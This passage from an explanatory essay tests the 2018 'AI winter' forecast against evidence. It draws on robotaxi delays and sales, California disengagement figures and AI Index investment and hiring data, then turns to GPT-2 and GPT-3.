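Brooks mostly attacked Brandom's summary of Ng, whose quoted words were milder. One of Brooks's readers observed that no car can avoid somebody who jumps out from behind a parked bus. Brooks's stronger point was that habits change over decades, so a company promising cars within a few years could not count on people adapting. The Uber crash, less than four months earlier, had shown the danger of relying on pedestrians to use crossings. Ng's proposal also conceded something to the winter forecast, because people would hardly need to adapt to cars that could handle any surprise.

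### Replies that could turn out to be wrong

Most of the replies were as hard to test as Piekniewski's forecast. Bigham did not say how large his harvest would be, and Littman said he was less worried, which was compatible with almost any outcome. Only a few people made testable predictions.

| Who, and when | Prediction | To be checked |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | Tesla software so reliable that nobody needs to pay attention | Mid-2020 |
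| Elon Musk, April 2019 | A million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 |
| Schuchmann, August 2019 | Cuts in government funding unlikely | "The next years" |
| Bayesian Investor, December 2019 | AI researchers spend more on computing in 2024 than in 2019 | After 2024 |
| Bayesian Investor, December 2019 | DeepMind grows more slowly but does not shrink | No date |
| Bayesian Investor, December 2019 | Robotaxis bring sustained growth in AI revenue | By about 2029 |

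Slashdot's *Tesla Plans To Launch a Robotaxi Network In 2020* (2019) quoted the mid-2020 deadline from TechCrunch. Piekniewski put the chance of a million robotaxis in 2020 at zero, one of his few forecasts with a number and a date. But that forecast was about Tesla's timetable, and a missed deadline would not show that an AI winter had begun.

Bayesian Investor came closest to testing the winter forecast by offering to bet on the computing prediction. The blog also gave odds on whether AI as a whole would decline over roughly five years: 10 per cent for a clear yes, 40 per cent for a clear no, and 50 per cent for an ambiguous answer. The ambiguous answer got half the probability because some areas might go bust while others grew, and a collapse among robotaxi companies alone would have been such a case.

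## Missed deadlines, cuts and sales in 2019 and 2020

For about two years from the spring of 2019, companies postponed their robotaxis, cut their budgets, and sold or closed their self-driving units. A company can miss a deadline because of weak technology, high costs, slow regulators or a pandemic, so the reasons executives gave are more direct evidence about a coming deep learning winter than the missed dates are. But executives choose reasons that suit them, and some of their explanations fit badly with what their companies were doing.

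### Delays and cuts in 2019

In April 2019 Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, admitted that the industry had "overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles". The Economist repeated the remark in an October editorial, which also ran in the Star Tribune as *So where are all those driverless cars?* (2019). Hackett had already dropped his predecessor's plan to put cars without steering wheels on the road by 2021, according to *Why Mercedes’s Self-Driving Trucks Are Set to Overtake Its Robotaxis* (Meyer, 2019).

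In June 2019, Apple bought Drive.ai, a start-up Andrew Ng had been involved with, days before the start-up planned to close. Drive.ai had 90 employees (Smart Cities Dive, 2019) and used deep learning in kits that added autonomy to existing vehicles (Demaitre, 2019, *Apple acquires Drive.ai as self-driving car drama continues*). FreightWaves' *Self-driving start-up Drive.ai acquired by Apple (with video)* put the likely price below the $77 million the company had raised and said Drive.ai had been looking for a buyer since February. Piekniewski counted the sale among the "cracks" in the industry's story. The investors did poorly, but many start-ups run out of money, and Apple hired dozens of Drive.ai's staff.

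On 24 July 2019, Cruise gave up on launching that year. Dan Ammann, who had moved from GM to run Cruise, announced the delay in a post reprinted in The Auto Channel's *GM Delays Launch Of Self-Driving Cruise* (2019). He wrote that Cruise needed many more test miles in San Francisco to reach the required performance and validate its safety, and he set no new date. Cruise was not short of money. It had raised $7.25 billion in the past year and planned to nearly double its engineering staff. Regulation was probably not the main problem either. White (2019), in *GM Cruise to Delay Commercial Launch of Self-Driving Cars to Beyond 2019*, reported that the government had delayed action for more than a year on GM's petition for a car without a steering wheel, but Ammann did not blame this for the delay.

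Ammann's explanation does not make clear how much of the delay came from bad driving and how much came from Cruise not yet being able to prove that its cars drove well. RAND had estimated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was as safe as human drivers. At the pace of Cruise's testing in California in 2019, that would take about 330 years. Every company therefore had to rely on weaker evidence, however good its software was. But a company confident in its cars could have started with a few in an easy area. The 2018 reports that Cruise's software sometimes could not tell whether an object was moving also suggest that it had real faults.

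Bryan Salesky, who ran Ford's self-driving partner Argo AI, described the technical difficulty more plainly that month, when Volkswagen agreed to invest in his company. The Los Angeles Times (2019) quoted him as saying that "all kinds of crazy things" happen on the road and are "not all that infrequent". He was describing the long tail, which he had good reason to play down in front of a new investor.

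On 27 September the bank Morgan Stanley cut its estimate of Waymo's value by 40 per cent, from $175 billion to $105 billion. Its analyst, Brian Nowak, wrote that the bank had underestimated how long safety drivers would stay in the cars and how slowly ride services would spread, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Waymo valuation slashed on autonomous vehicle tech delays* (2019). Safety drivers have to be paid, so each extra year of using them reduces the expected profit. Nowak remained optimistic about the technology in the long run, and his lower estimate was still very high for a business with so few customers.

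Daimler followed on 14 November, when its new chief executive, Ola Källenius, spoke of a "reality check" and said the company would "rightsize" its spending on robotaxis. His predecessor, Dieter Zetsche, had predicted cars that needed no human intervention by 2025. Carrier Management (2019) reported two reasons. Engineers had found it harder than they expected to make the cars safe in crowded cities, and a large fleet would tie up a lot of capital for uncertain earnings. The second reason would have applied even if the cars had worked, because Daimler would have been entering a crowded ride-hailing market.

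Daimler turned to trucks instead. Its spokesman, Bernhard Weidemann, told Meyer that trucks spend about 80 per cent of their time on high-speed freeways, so software could drive there and people could handle the streets at either end. Daimler admitted that its engineers had been too optimistic, but Weidemann would not name the technical problems with city driving, for competitive reasons, so it is unclear whether perception, prediction or planning had held them back.

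### Starsky's closing statement

Starsky Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, had been building similar trucks. Its software drove on the highway, and remote operators took over on local streets. On 19 March 2020, *Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown* (Crowe, 2020) reported that the company was closing and quoted at length from a blog post by its co-founder and chief executive, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher. The post is the most direct statement by a failed company that deep learning was to blame, though he directed his criticism at "supervised machine learning", which means training on examples that people have labelled. He wrote that it "doesn't live up to the hype" and called it a sophisticated pattern-matching tool.

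Seltz-Axmacher argued that the industry had expected exponential improvement but was getting an S-curve, in which progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again. The better a model becomes, the harder it is to find new situations that it gets wrong, and the more accurate the data has to be to improve it. A simple calculation shows why the first of these is expensive. To collect N failures to learn from, a company must drive

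miles needed = N × miles per failure

If the software fails once every 1,000 miles, finding 100 failures takes about 100,000 miles of testing. After a tenfold improvement, finding the next 100 takes about a million miles. Seltz-Axmacher told The Economist that many people had expected the last 10 per cent of the problem to be harder than the first 90, but not "ten thousand times harder" (reposted as Ximalaya's *Automobiles*).

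The calculation assumes that a company pays for every mile and learns the same amount from every failure. Tesla's customers drove its test miles without pay, Waymo generated extra situations in simulation, and a better training method could get more out of each example. Starsky was also a poor test of the limits of machine learning because it had raised only about $21 million in total, while Cruise raised more than 300 times that amount in one year.

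Seltz-Axmacher also blamed "timing, more than anything else", and mentioned disappointing stock-market launches by technology companies and a trucking recession that had lasted about 18 months. Investors disliked Starsky's plan to operate its own trucks and were not impressed by its spending on safety. A $20 million funding round had already collapsed in November 2019, so the pandemic did not cause the failure.

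The weakest premise of Piekniewski's argument was that disappointment with self-driving vehicles would spread to AI as a whole. Seltz-Axmacher described a similar spread, but only within the autonomous vehicle industry: "When investors cool on a space, they generally cool on the entire space." He expected the companies betting on safe AI drivers to lose momentum for two years and then get almost no investment for several more. He made no such forecast for speech recognition or online advertising.

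### The sales of 2020 and 2021

Amazon agreed to buy Zoox in June 2020. The start-up had nearly 1,000 employees and was designing an electric robotaxi from scratch. Amazon presented the purchase as a way to get the robotaxi built, and kept Zoox's managers in charge. The price suggests that Zoox was in a weak position. AutoTechInsight's *M&A* put the reported price at $1.2 billion, while The Verge's *Amazon is acquiring self-driving car startup Zoox* put the company's valuation two years earlier at $3.2 billion.

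On 7 December 2020 Uber agreed to transfer its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, to the start-up Aurora. Uber (2020) told the American securities regulator that it would also invest $400 million in cash, so it was effectively paying Aurora to take the unit. It received 26 per cent of the enlarged company. Crowe (2020) reported in *Uber sells self-driving unit to Aurora, ending a tumultuous era* that the unit's 1,200 staff would join a company of 600. The pandemic had reduced demand for Uber's rides that year, and Uber was cutting costs to reach a profit. Aurora (2020) said the purchase would speed up development of its own driving system.

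Lyft sold its self-driving unit, Level 5, to a Toyota subsidiary in April 2021 for $550 million. It expected the sale to save about $100 million a year, which would bring it closer to a profit. Both big American ride-hailing companies had now stopped developing their own self-driving cars.

The pandemic probably hastened these last two deals, but it cannot explain the retreat as a whole, because most of the delays and cuts came before it. The changes in value also went in both directions:

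| Company | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $175 billion (2018 estimate) | $105 billion (September 2019 estimate) |
| Drive.ai | $200 million (at one time) | Probably under $77 million (sale, June 2019) |
| Zoox | $3.2 billion (July 2018) | $1.2 billion (reported price, June 2020) |
| Uber's unit | $7.25 billion (2019) | $4 billion (December 2020) |
| Aurora | $2.5 billion (2019) | $10 billion, including Uber's unit (December 2020) |

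The figures for Uber's unit come from Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020). Aurora's valuation rose partly because of the merger. Chapman and Hull (2020) reported in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* that Uber and the unit's investors and employees would together hold 40 per cent of the new company. Aurora's existing shareholders would hold the other 60 per cent, worth about $6 billion on paper, which was more than twice Aurora's entire value a year earlier. Investors were backing fewer companies, but they had not lost interest in self-driving cars altogether.

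### What the disengagement reports measured

Sceptics still preferred California's disengagement reports as a measure of technical progress. The state published the 2019 figures, covering about 2.88 million miles, early in 2020. VentureBeat put Waymo's rate at 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles, and its totals for Cruise work out at 0.082. The table gives the same data as miles per disengagement, with some figures calculated from the totals.

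| Company | Miles in 2019 | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement, 2018 | Miles per disengagement, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 205 | 18,050 |
| Waymo | 1.45 million | about 110 | 11,017 | 13,219 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 5,205 | 12,221 |
| Pony.ai | 174,845 | 27 | 1,022 | 6,476 |
| Zoox | 67,015 | 42 | 1,922 | 1,596 |
| Apple | 7,544 | 64 | 1.1 | 118 |
| Lyft | 42,930 | 1,667 | – | 26 |

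On this measure Baidu had the best self-driving car in California, after improving almost ninetyfold in a year. In *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2020 update*, Piekniewski (2020) said the numbers looked "cooked" and suggested that a company could get such a result by circling on a well-marked freeway in good weather. He had no evidence that Baidu had done this, but the rules didn't prevent it.

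Under the law, a driver's takeover counts only when safety requires it immediately, and each company decides which events qualify. Apple's apparent improvement, for example, came partly from a change in what it counted. *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, a 4brad post by the self-driving commentator Brad Templeton, explains that Apple reported everything in the first half of 2018, including routine software warnings, and then only significant events. Cruise split its 2019 report in two because it had upgraded its software and revised its testing procedures during the year. Its figure rose from 7,635 miles in the first half to 20,110 in the second, and outsiders could not tell how much of the increase came from better driving.

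Differences between roads distort the comparison further. Chris Urmson, who ran Aurora, asked whether 100 million miles on flat, empty roads could be compared with 100 miles in a busy city. The reports also leave out driving outside California. Waymo did most of its large-scale driving around Phoenix. Tesla was developing its software with data from more than 400,000 customers' cars, but it reported 12.2 autonomous miles in California for the whole year.

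Even an honest count says little about safety. Companies train safety drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and Templeton pointed out that many of these interventions prevent nothing worse than an awkward manoeuvre. Waymo replayed each one in simulation to find out what would have happened otherwise. If a share q of disengagements would have ended in a crash, then without a safety driver:

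miles per crash = miles per disengagement ÷ q

Templeton put American drivers at roughly one minor knock every 100,000 miles and one crash reported to the police every 500,000. Waymo's cars would have matched the first rate in 2019 if about one in eight disengagements would otherwise have led to a knock, and the second if about one in 38 would have led to a reported crash. Nobody outside Waymo knew what share of disengagements would have led to either.

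Every year, Piekniewski compared the rate of disengagements in self-driving cars with the rate of crashes by human drivers. In 2020 he found that disengagements at Waymo and Cruise were still about ten times as frequent as human crashes, even on the highest estimate of human crashes. He accepted that not every disengagement would have caused a crash, but thought that a large number could have ended badly. He wrote that if the trend continued, nobody should expect a safe self-driving car in less than ten years. He also suspected that Waymo's improvement was already slowing.

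The trend depended heavily on the company and the year. Waymo's miles per disengagement almost doubled in 2018 but rose by only 20 per cent in 2019, while Cruise's more than doubled in 2019. At their 2019 rates, a tenfold improvement would take Waymo nearly 13 years and Cruise less than three. Piekniewski was right to call the numbers "very close to meaningless", but that criticism also applied to his own ten-year estimate.

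### Waymo in 2020

Waymo was an exception to the general retreat. In March 2020, the month Starsky closed, it raised $2.25 billion in its first funding from outside Alphabet, and by May the total had reached $3 billion. Investors were still willing to fund some self-driving companies, but they had become choosier about price. CleanTechnica's *Waymo, Worth Way Less Than First Thought, Is Pondering Its Future* (2020) expressed disbelief at the earlier $175 billion valuation of a company with "virtually no income and a lot of outgo".

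Early in 2020 Waymo was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week around Phoenix, but only 5 to 10 per cent of them, or between 50 and 200, had no safety driver. These driverless rides were available to a few hundred people. Piekniewski went to a festival in Phoenix where Waymo had offered rides, and found that the company had sent four cars and run out of rides within two hours. He took this as a sign that the technology did not work, since a working system could have run all day. Waymo may equally have been cautious, or had a small budget for festivals.

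The pandemic halted Waymo's service in spring 2020. On 8 October 2020 Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of greater Phoenix, almost two years after it had planned to launch such a service. The service was Level 4 and ran in one of the easiest places in America to drive, so it did not refute doubts about Level 5. Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, had said that autonomous cars would probably never drive in all conditions. But the driverless cars now carrying the public relied on deep learning to detect pedestrians.

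### Who blamed deep learning

The Economist's editorial of October 2019 went furthest in drawing a lesson about AI from the delays. It argued that the cars were supposed to showcase AI, so their troubles showed the limits of machine learning. People learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while Waymo's cars had driven over 10 million miles and still fell short. The cars also handled situations unlike those in their training data poorly, such as a light aircraft landing on a busy road, as had happened in Washington state that August.

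The comparison with learner drivers is somewhat unfair, though it does show that machine learning was inefficient. A learner has spent at least 15 years learning to see, judge distances and guess what other people will do. A company also needs to train its software only once before copying it to every car, so it can give the software far more practice than a person could get. The point about unfamiliar situations is more serious for driving, because a car that meets one at speed has little time to ask for help.

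Two months later, about 13,000 people went to Vancouver for NeurIPS, the leading academic conference on machine learning. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told them that the field was "kind of like the dog who caught the car". He said it had reached its goals with deep learning, but the method did not seem well suited to many of the remaining problems. Yoshua Bengio, one of deep learning's pioneers, said that machines learned "in a very narrow way" and still made stupid mistakes. Facebook's head of AI had recently warned that the field could not keep progressing just with bigger systems, more data and more computing power.

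Brendan Dixon collected these remarks in Mind Matters' *Just a light frost—or AI winter?* as evidence that "the end is near". He said his article a year earlier had warned that the hype would probably lead to another AI winter. The speakers were asking for new research. A scientist who calls current methods too narrow may be arguing for more funding, and Bengio and Agüera y Arcas both urged their audience to look to biology for ideas. Their criticisms concerned reasoning, flexibility and social intelligence, and robotaxis were at most an example.

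*Biggest AI Stories of 2019* (2019), in Ng's newsletter The Batch, covered the stall in self-driving cars separately from progress in language models. The item "Driverless Cars Stall" blamed rare and dangerous situations that engineers did not yet know how to model, as well as the cost and scarcity of lidar. Another item described a leap in the ability of language models, which anyone judging deep learning by cars alone would have missed.

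In January 2020 the BBC article *Researchers* asked whether an AI winter was close. Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt University spoke of a "general feeling of plateau", and Noel Sharkey of Sheffield University preferred the term "AI autumn". The researchers were mostly disappointed that machines with general, human-like intelligence seemed no nearer. The article barely mentioned driving, except in a list of complex tasks that machines had mastered, alongside playing Go and identifying faces.

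The Economist returned to the subject in June with a series of articles, and the one on driverless cars opened with Starsky's closure. Mary Cummings of Duke University told the magazine that AI systems were "fundamentally brittle" because they could not reason about how the world works when their sensors gave unclear signals. She thought there was "a scientific reason" why current technology would not produce full self-driving, and expected more from slow delivery vehicles and cars confined to small areas. The Economist also wrote that Waymo relied on human safety drivers, although Waymo had been giving rides without them before the pandemic.

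Cross wrote in the lead article, *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in*, that self-driving cars "may never arrive at all" without another breakthrough. He also cited a survey by the venture-capital fund MMC, which found that 40 per cent of European "AI start-ups" did not seem to use any AI. He accepted most of what the sceptics believed about driving and deep learning, but he rejected their conclusion about money and thought a full winter unlikely, because so many people and businesses were already using the technology. Tech Brew's *Despite Tech Challenges, AI Is Not Experiencing a "Winter" in 2020* (2020) took a similar view in response to the series, conceding that AI might not be living up to the hype.

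## Money, jobs and papers in AI from 2018 to 2020

The cuts and sales among robotaxi companies could lead to an AI winter only if investors also lost faith in AI companies unrelated to cars. The fullest figures on this come from the AI Index, an annual Stanford University report on AI investment, hiring and research.

AI Index (2018) reported that venture capital for American AI start-ups rose 4.5-fold between 2013 and 2017, before the winter forecast, while venture capital for all American start-ups roughly doubled. The table shows the next three years, using figures from AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*.

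| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies | $36.6 billion | $38.7 billion | $42.2 billion |
| Change from the year before | +59.0% | +5.7% | +9.3% |
| Number of newly funded AI companies | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| AI job postings in the United States | – | 325,724 | 300,999 |
| Growth in AI journal papers | – | 19.6% | 34.5% |

### Investment

Private investment rose every year, but its growth slowed abruptly in 2019. This is partly because a few Chinese firms raised exceptionally large sums in 2018, which makes 2019 look weaker by comparison, according to *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019).

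For this series, the data firm Quid used the company databases CapIQ and Crunchbase to add up the money that went to AI start-ups that had raised more than $400,000. The series leaves out government grants and large companies' spending on their own research.

The number of newly funded companies best fits the winter forecast. It peaked in 2017 and then fell for three years, so more money was going to fewer start-ups. Piekniewski had expected seed funding to fall first, which would reduce the number of new companies. That number would also fall in a maturing industry, as investors give larger sums to the companies they expect to succeed.

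Piekniewski claimed that each death caused by a self-driving car, and each AI start-up that quietly closed, would halve the number of willing investors. This prediction did badly, as Perrault and colleagues counted 4,403 AI companies that received investment in the year to July 2019, after the Uber crash.

A broader measure of AI investment, which adds acquisitions, stock-market launches and minority stakes to private investment, rose 40 per cent in 2020 to $67.9 billion. More than half of the increase came from acquisitions. Two of the largest were Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, which makes networking equipment, and Capgemini's purchase of Altran, an engineering consultancy. Neither deal is much evidence of confidence in deep learning, so private investment is the better measure of that confidence for these years.

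### How much of the money went to cars

Piekniewski had called autonomous vehicles the "focal point" of investment in AI. They were the largest category in the 2019 report, with $7.7 billion, but made up only 9.9 per cent of the total. Drug and cancer research came next with 6.1 per cent, followed by facial recognition with 6.0 per cent.

The report's text describes the $7.7 billion as the past year's investment, but a note under the chart gives the period as January 2018 to October 2019. The note must be right, because $7.7 billion is 9.9 per cent of the total that start-ups raised in 2018 ($40.4 billion) and in 2019 up to early November ($37.4 billion).

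A tenth is probably too low for the self-driving share. Cruise alone raised $7.25 billion in the year before it postponed its launch in July 2019. If the category included all of that, only $450 million would be left for all other self-driving companies worldwide. The analysts may have left Cruise out because it belonged to GM. Adding its $7.25 billion to both the category and the total would raise the share to about 18 per cent. Waymo's budget, which Alphabet paid, is missing too, but so is everything else that large technology companies spent on AI internally.

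Self-driving cars drew too small a share of private AI investment to have caused a winter by themselves. If investors had abandoned them completely and changed nothing else, private investment in AI would have fallen by a tenth to a fifth, less than it had grown in 2018 alone.

Autonomous vehicles received $4.5 billion in 2020, about 11 per cent of private investment in AI. The average for the earlier period works out at $4.2 billion a year, so on these figures investment did not fall, though the two reports may have defined the category differently. Investment may have become more concentrated. Waymo raised $3 billion from outside investors that spring, and if the AI Index counted this, all other self-driving companies shared the remaining $1.5 billion.

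### The pandemic year

The *2021 AI Index Report*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found that hiring and private investment in AI both grew in 2020 and suggested that the pandemic had not significantly harmed either. Andrew Ng's newsletter, which in 2019 had discussed the danger of an AI winter, reported the new figures under the headline *AI for Business Is Booming*.

The boom was concentrated in a few fields. Companies working on drugs and cancer received $13.8 billion in 2020, about 4.5 times as much as in 2019. That is an increase of more than $10 billion, while total private investment grew by only $3.6 billion. If the categories add up to the total, investment in everything else fell by about a fifth, from roughly $35.6 billion to $28.4 billion. Education companies also did well, largely because of one online platform in China.

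The pandemic explains this fall at least as well as a general loss of investor interest in AI, the explanation a sceptic could have given. Stanford HAI reported that investment was strongest in sectors closely linked to Covid, and investors who were suddenly keen on drug discovery had less money for other things. They were still choosing AI companies, so they had evidently not concluded from the robotaxi delays that the technology didn't work.

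Most established companies kept their investment in AI steady. McKinsey surveyed 2,395 people about their employers' use of AI. Half said that the pandemic had not affected their company's investment in AI, 27 per cent said that investment had gone up, and fewer than a quarter said that it had gone down. Respondents in the car and assembly industry were among the most likely to report an increase. This is consistent with carmakers cutting their robotaxi budgets in the same period, because companies in that industry used AI mostly in manufacturing.

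Mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors fell by 8.5 per cent in 2020, though executives also had the pandemic to discuss that year.

### Jobs

The clearest fall in the 2021 AI Index report is in American job postings. The analytics firm Burning Glass collected advertisements from more than 45,000 websites, removed duplicates and searched the text for AI skills. It found 24,725 fewer AI postings in 2020 than in 2019. AI Index puts the drop at 8.2 per cent, but it seems to have divided by the 2020 total. Measured from 2019, the drop is 7.6 per cent.

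AI's share of all American job postings also fell, for the first time in six years. If employers had cut all kinds of hiring equally, the share would have stayed the same, so the pandemic is a less obvious explanation. The pandemic could still have lowered the share by hitting employers of AI specialists harder than hospitals or warehouses. The AI Index listed the pandemic and a more mature American job market as possible reasons.

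The share fell for every group of AI skills, including neural networks, and not only for autonomous driving, as one would expect if employers had lost confidence in AI generally. But it did not fall in any of the five other countries Burning Glass covered (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore), where employers had read the same news about Uber, Waymo and Tesla.

For a second measure of the American job market, the networking site LinkedIn counted members with AI skills or AI jobs who started with a new employer, and divided that count by its total membership in the country. By this measure, AI hiring in the United States in 2020 was 2.1 times its 2016 level, and it grew that year in all 14 countries studied. However, members list their own skills, so the figure can also rise because more of them choose to list AI skills.

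Demand had been growing fast. Openings for deep learning skills on the job site Monster rose 35-fold between 2015 and 2017, though from a very low base. In the United States, AI's share of job postings rose from 0.3 per cent in 2012 to 0.8 per cent in 2019. After such growth, a fall of 7.6 per cent was a pause, and in early 2021 nobody could tell whether it would last.

### Papers and conferences

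AI research grew throughout this period. The number of AI journal papers rose faster in 2020 than in 2019, and researchers posted 34,736 AI papers in 2020 on the main public server for unreviewed work, compared with 5,478 in 2015. AI's share of all peer-reviewed publications rose from 1.3 per cent in 2011 to 3.8 per cent in 2019. These counts come from large publication databases, such as Elsevier's Scopus, that use software to identify AI papers. AI Index put the accuracy of its Scopus data at 84 per cent. The number of conference papers grew by only about 9 per cent from 2010 to 2019.

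Papers are a poor early warning of a winter, because a 2020 paper often depends on a grant awarded two or three years earlier and a student who chose the subject even before that.

Conference attendance responds faster, but it measures enthusiasm more than funding. NeurIPS expected 13,500 people in 2019, 41 per cent more than the year before. Attendance at nine large conferences almost doubled in 2020, but most of them had moved online and no longer required travel, so the figure cannot sensibly be compared with earlier ones. According to the 2018 report, conferences on symbolic reasoning had grown very little. Marcus wanted the field to combine deep learning with symbolic methods, but researchers were not yet taking up symbolic methods in large numbers.

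### DeepMind, Microsoft and Element AI

People on both sides of the argument also relied on news about single companies, and sometimes on the same news, such as DeepMind's losses. *AI Winter Sets In* mentioned the losses but still called a winter unlikely. Piekniewski argued in November 2019 that they showed other investors in AI what returns to expect, and wrote that DeepMind had lost almost half a billion dollars in a year "playing Starcraft", a video game. A loss of that size does show that the research was not paying for itself, but it also shows that Alphabet was still willing to fund it, which it would not have been in a winter.

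Microsoft's 2019 promise to invest $1 billion in OpenAI is harder to reconcile with the forecast of a winter, because it was a large new commitment made more than a year after the Uber crash. Piekniewski pointed out that the companies had not disclosed the terms and repeated rumours that much of the money would return to Microsoft as fees for its cloud computing service. If the rumours were true, the investment cost Microsoft less than it appeared to, but OpenAI would still have received the computing power it needed to train larger models.

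Element AI, a Canadian start-up, is better evidence for the sceptics. It raised money in 2019 without any increase in its valuation, and replaced its chief executive. Piekniewski thought it had never worked out what it was selling. Ontario also cut AI research, but the cut was small compared with the plans of the United States government, whose agencies expected to spend nearly $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year. That estimate, which Perrault and colleagues took partly from Bloomberg Government, includes $4 billion for the Defense Department. Fiscal 2020 was the first year the government asked its agencies to count their AI spending, so there is no earlier total to compare it with.

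### What the figures could show by early 2021

Spending on a technology lags behind confidence in it. A venture capital fund usually spends several years investing the money it has raised, and a company that has hired a research team does not dismiss it after one bad quarter. Piekniewski could therefore fairly say that rising investment in 2018 and 2019 did not prove him wrong.

Job postings and first investments in new companies lag less than the other series because they can change within months. By 2020 first investments had fallen, and so had postings, at least in the United States. Someone reading the AI Index in March 2021 could reasonably have thought that a mild downturn was starting, but the report contained no sign that robotaxis had caused it. Investors were putting about as much into self-driving as before, and the largest shift of money was towards drug discovery.

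### Investment since 2020

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives total investment in AI, including acquisitions, for every year from 2013 to 2025. The percentages below are calculated from those totals.

| Year | Corporate investment in AI | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $79.6 billion | +48% |
| 2019 | $103.3 billion | +30% |
| 2020 | $221.9 billion | +115% |
| 2021 | $360.7 billion | +63% |
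| 2022 | $253.3 billion | −30% |
| 2023 | $201.0 billion | −21% |
| 2024 | $253.0 billion | +26% |
| 2025 | $581.7 billion | +130% |

The amounts are much higher than in the older reports. The total for 2019 was over $70 billion in the 2019 report, $48.9 billion in the 2021 report and $103.3 billion in this one. Databases add deals they missed, and when a company is newly classified as an AI company, its earlier funding may be added to past totals. Amounts from different editions are therefore not comparable, and even the trend within one edition is uncertain. In the revised series, the 2019 slowdown is much milder and growth in 2020 is very fast.

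Investment fell by 44 per cent in the two years after 2021, the closest thing to a winter in these data. *The Prospect of an AI Winter* had defined a winter as a fall of 50 per cent. But investment fell from an exceptional peak, and the 2023 total was still almost twice that of 2019. The steep rise in interest rates in 2022 and investors' retreat from technology companies of all kinds are a more likely cause than disappointment with self-driving cars.

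Private investment alone reached $344.7 billion in 2025, more than double the 2024 figure. Nearly half of it, $170.9 billion, went to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In March 2025 OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round, almost as much as the 2021 report recorded for all private AI companies worldwide in 2020. The number of newly funded companies, which had been the best sign of a coming winter, rose by 71 per cent in 2025 to 3,499.

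This money is very concentrated, with American companies receiving 83 per cent of private investment in 2025 and 28 deals worth more than $1 billion each. Investors who depend on so few companies could still suffer a crash, and high spending does not prove that they will earn it back. But investment in 2025 was about seven times as high as in 2018, when a winter that was "well on its way" that May should have reduced it. Piekniewski had also assumed that no other use of AI would replace driving as a reason to invest. In 2019 he dismissed GPT-2 as a "gibberish manufacturing machine", but generative AI went on to attract far more money than self-driving cars ever had.

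## GPT-2, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 as tests of the forecast

The research behind the generative AI boom was already under way while people were arguing about an AI winter. In 2018 Piekniewski claimed that deep learning did not scale, meaning that larger networks brought little improvement, and Chollet thought progress was the slowest in five years. Three systems soon tested those claims: GPT-2 in February 2019, GPT-3 in May 2020 and AlphaFold 2 in November 2020. They are useful evidence because they had nothing to do with cars. If self-driving cars were late because deep learning had reached a general limit, that limit should have appeared in language and biology too.

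### GPT-2

GPT-2 is a language model, a network that estimates which word will come next in a text. Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives a whole text a probability by multiplying together the probability of each token, given the tokens before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the network's parameters, mostly weights, so that the network assigns a high probability to real text. This is self-supervised learning, so the text needs no labels. To write something new, the model repeatedly picks a likely next token and adds it to the text.

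Radford, Wu and colleagues described four language models in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, ranging from 117 million parameters to 1.5 billion in the largest, GPT-2. All four were transformers, networks that can draw directly on any earlier token when predicting the next one. For training text, the team collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with at least three points from other users as a rough sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. This left about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

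The team then gave GPT-2 tasks it had not been specially trained for. It set records on seven of eight tests of predicting text. One of these, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage, which people can guess only if they have read the earlier sentences. GPT-2 got 63 per cent right, compared with 59 per cent for the best earlier system. To get a summary, the team added "TL;DR:" to the end of an article, as web users do before summarising something. GPT-2 could also translate some French into English, although the team had tried to remove all foreign-language pages from its training data and had accidentally left only about 10 megabytes of French.

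Most of GPT-2's results were still crude. Its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article, and it answered only 4.1 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly. Radford and colleagues judged its performance "still far from use-able" in practice. But the largest version answered about five times as many of those questions correctly as the smallest, and larger versions did better on most of the other tests too. Even the largest had not learned everything it could from its training text, so there was good reason to try a bigger one.

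### GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) described GPT-3, a network of nearly the same design as GPT-2 with more than 100 times as many parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Most of the text came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, which OpenAI filtered from 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions on the same number of tokens to see what difference size made.

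Until then, researchers who wanted a language model to do a particular task usually trained it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues did not change GPT-3's parameters and instead put the examples in the prompt, the text that the model has to continue. A prompt might list several English words with their French translations and end with one more English word, so that the most likely continuation is its translation. This is called few-shot learning, and the team typically used 10 to 100 examples.

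| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, several examples | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: last word of a passage | 63.2 | 76.2 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| CoQA: conversation about a text | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 | Over 90 |
| Natural Questions: facts | 4.1 | 14.6 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| TriviaQA: facts | – | 64.3 | 71.2 | 68.0 |

Specialised systems still outperformed GPT-3 on CoQA and Natural Questions, but it came fairly close to some of them without training on the tasks. On verbal analogies from an American college entrance exam, GPT-3 scored 65 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the average applicant.

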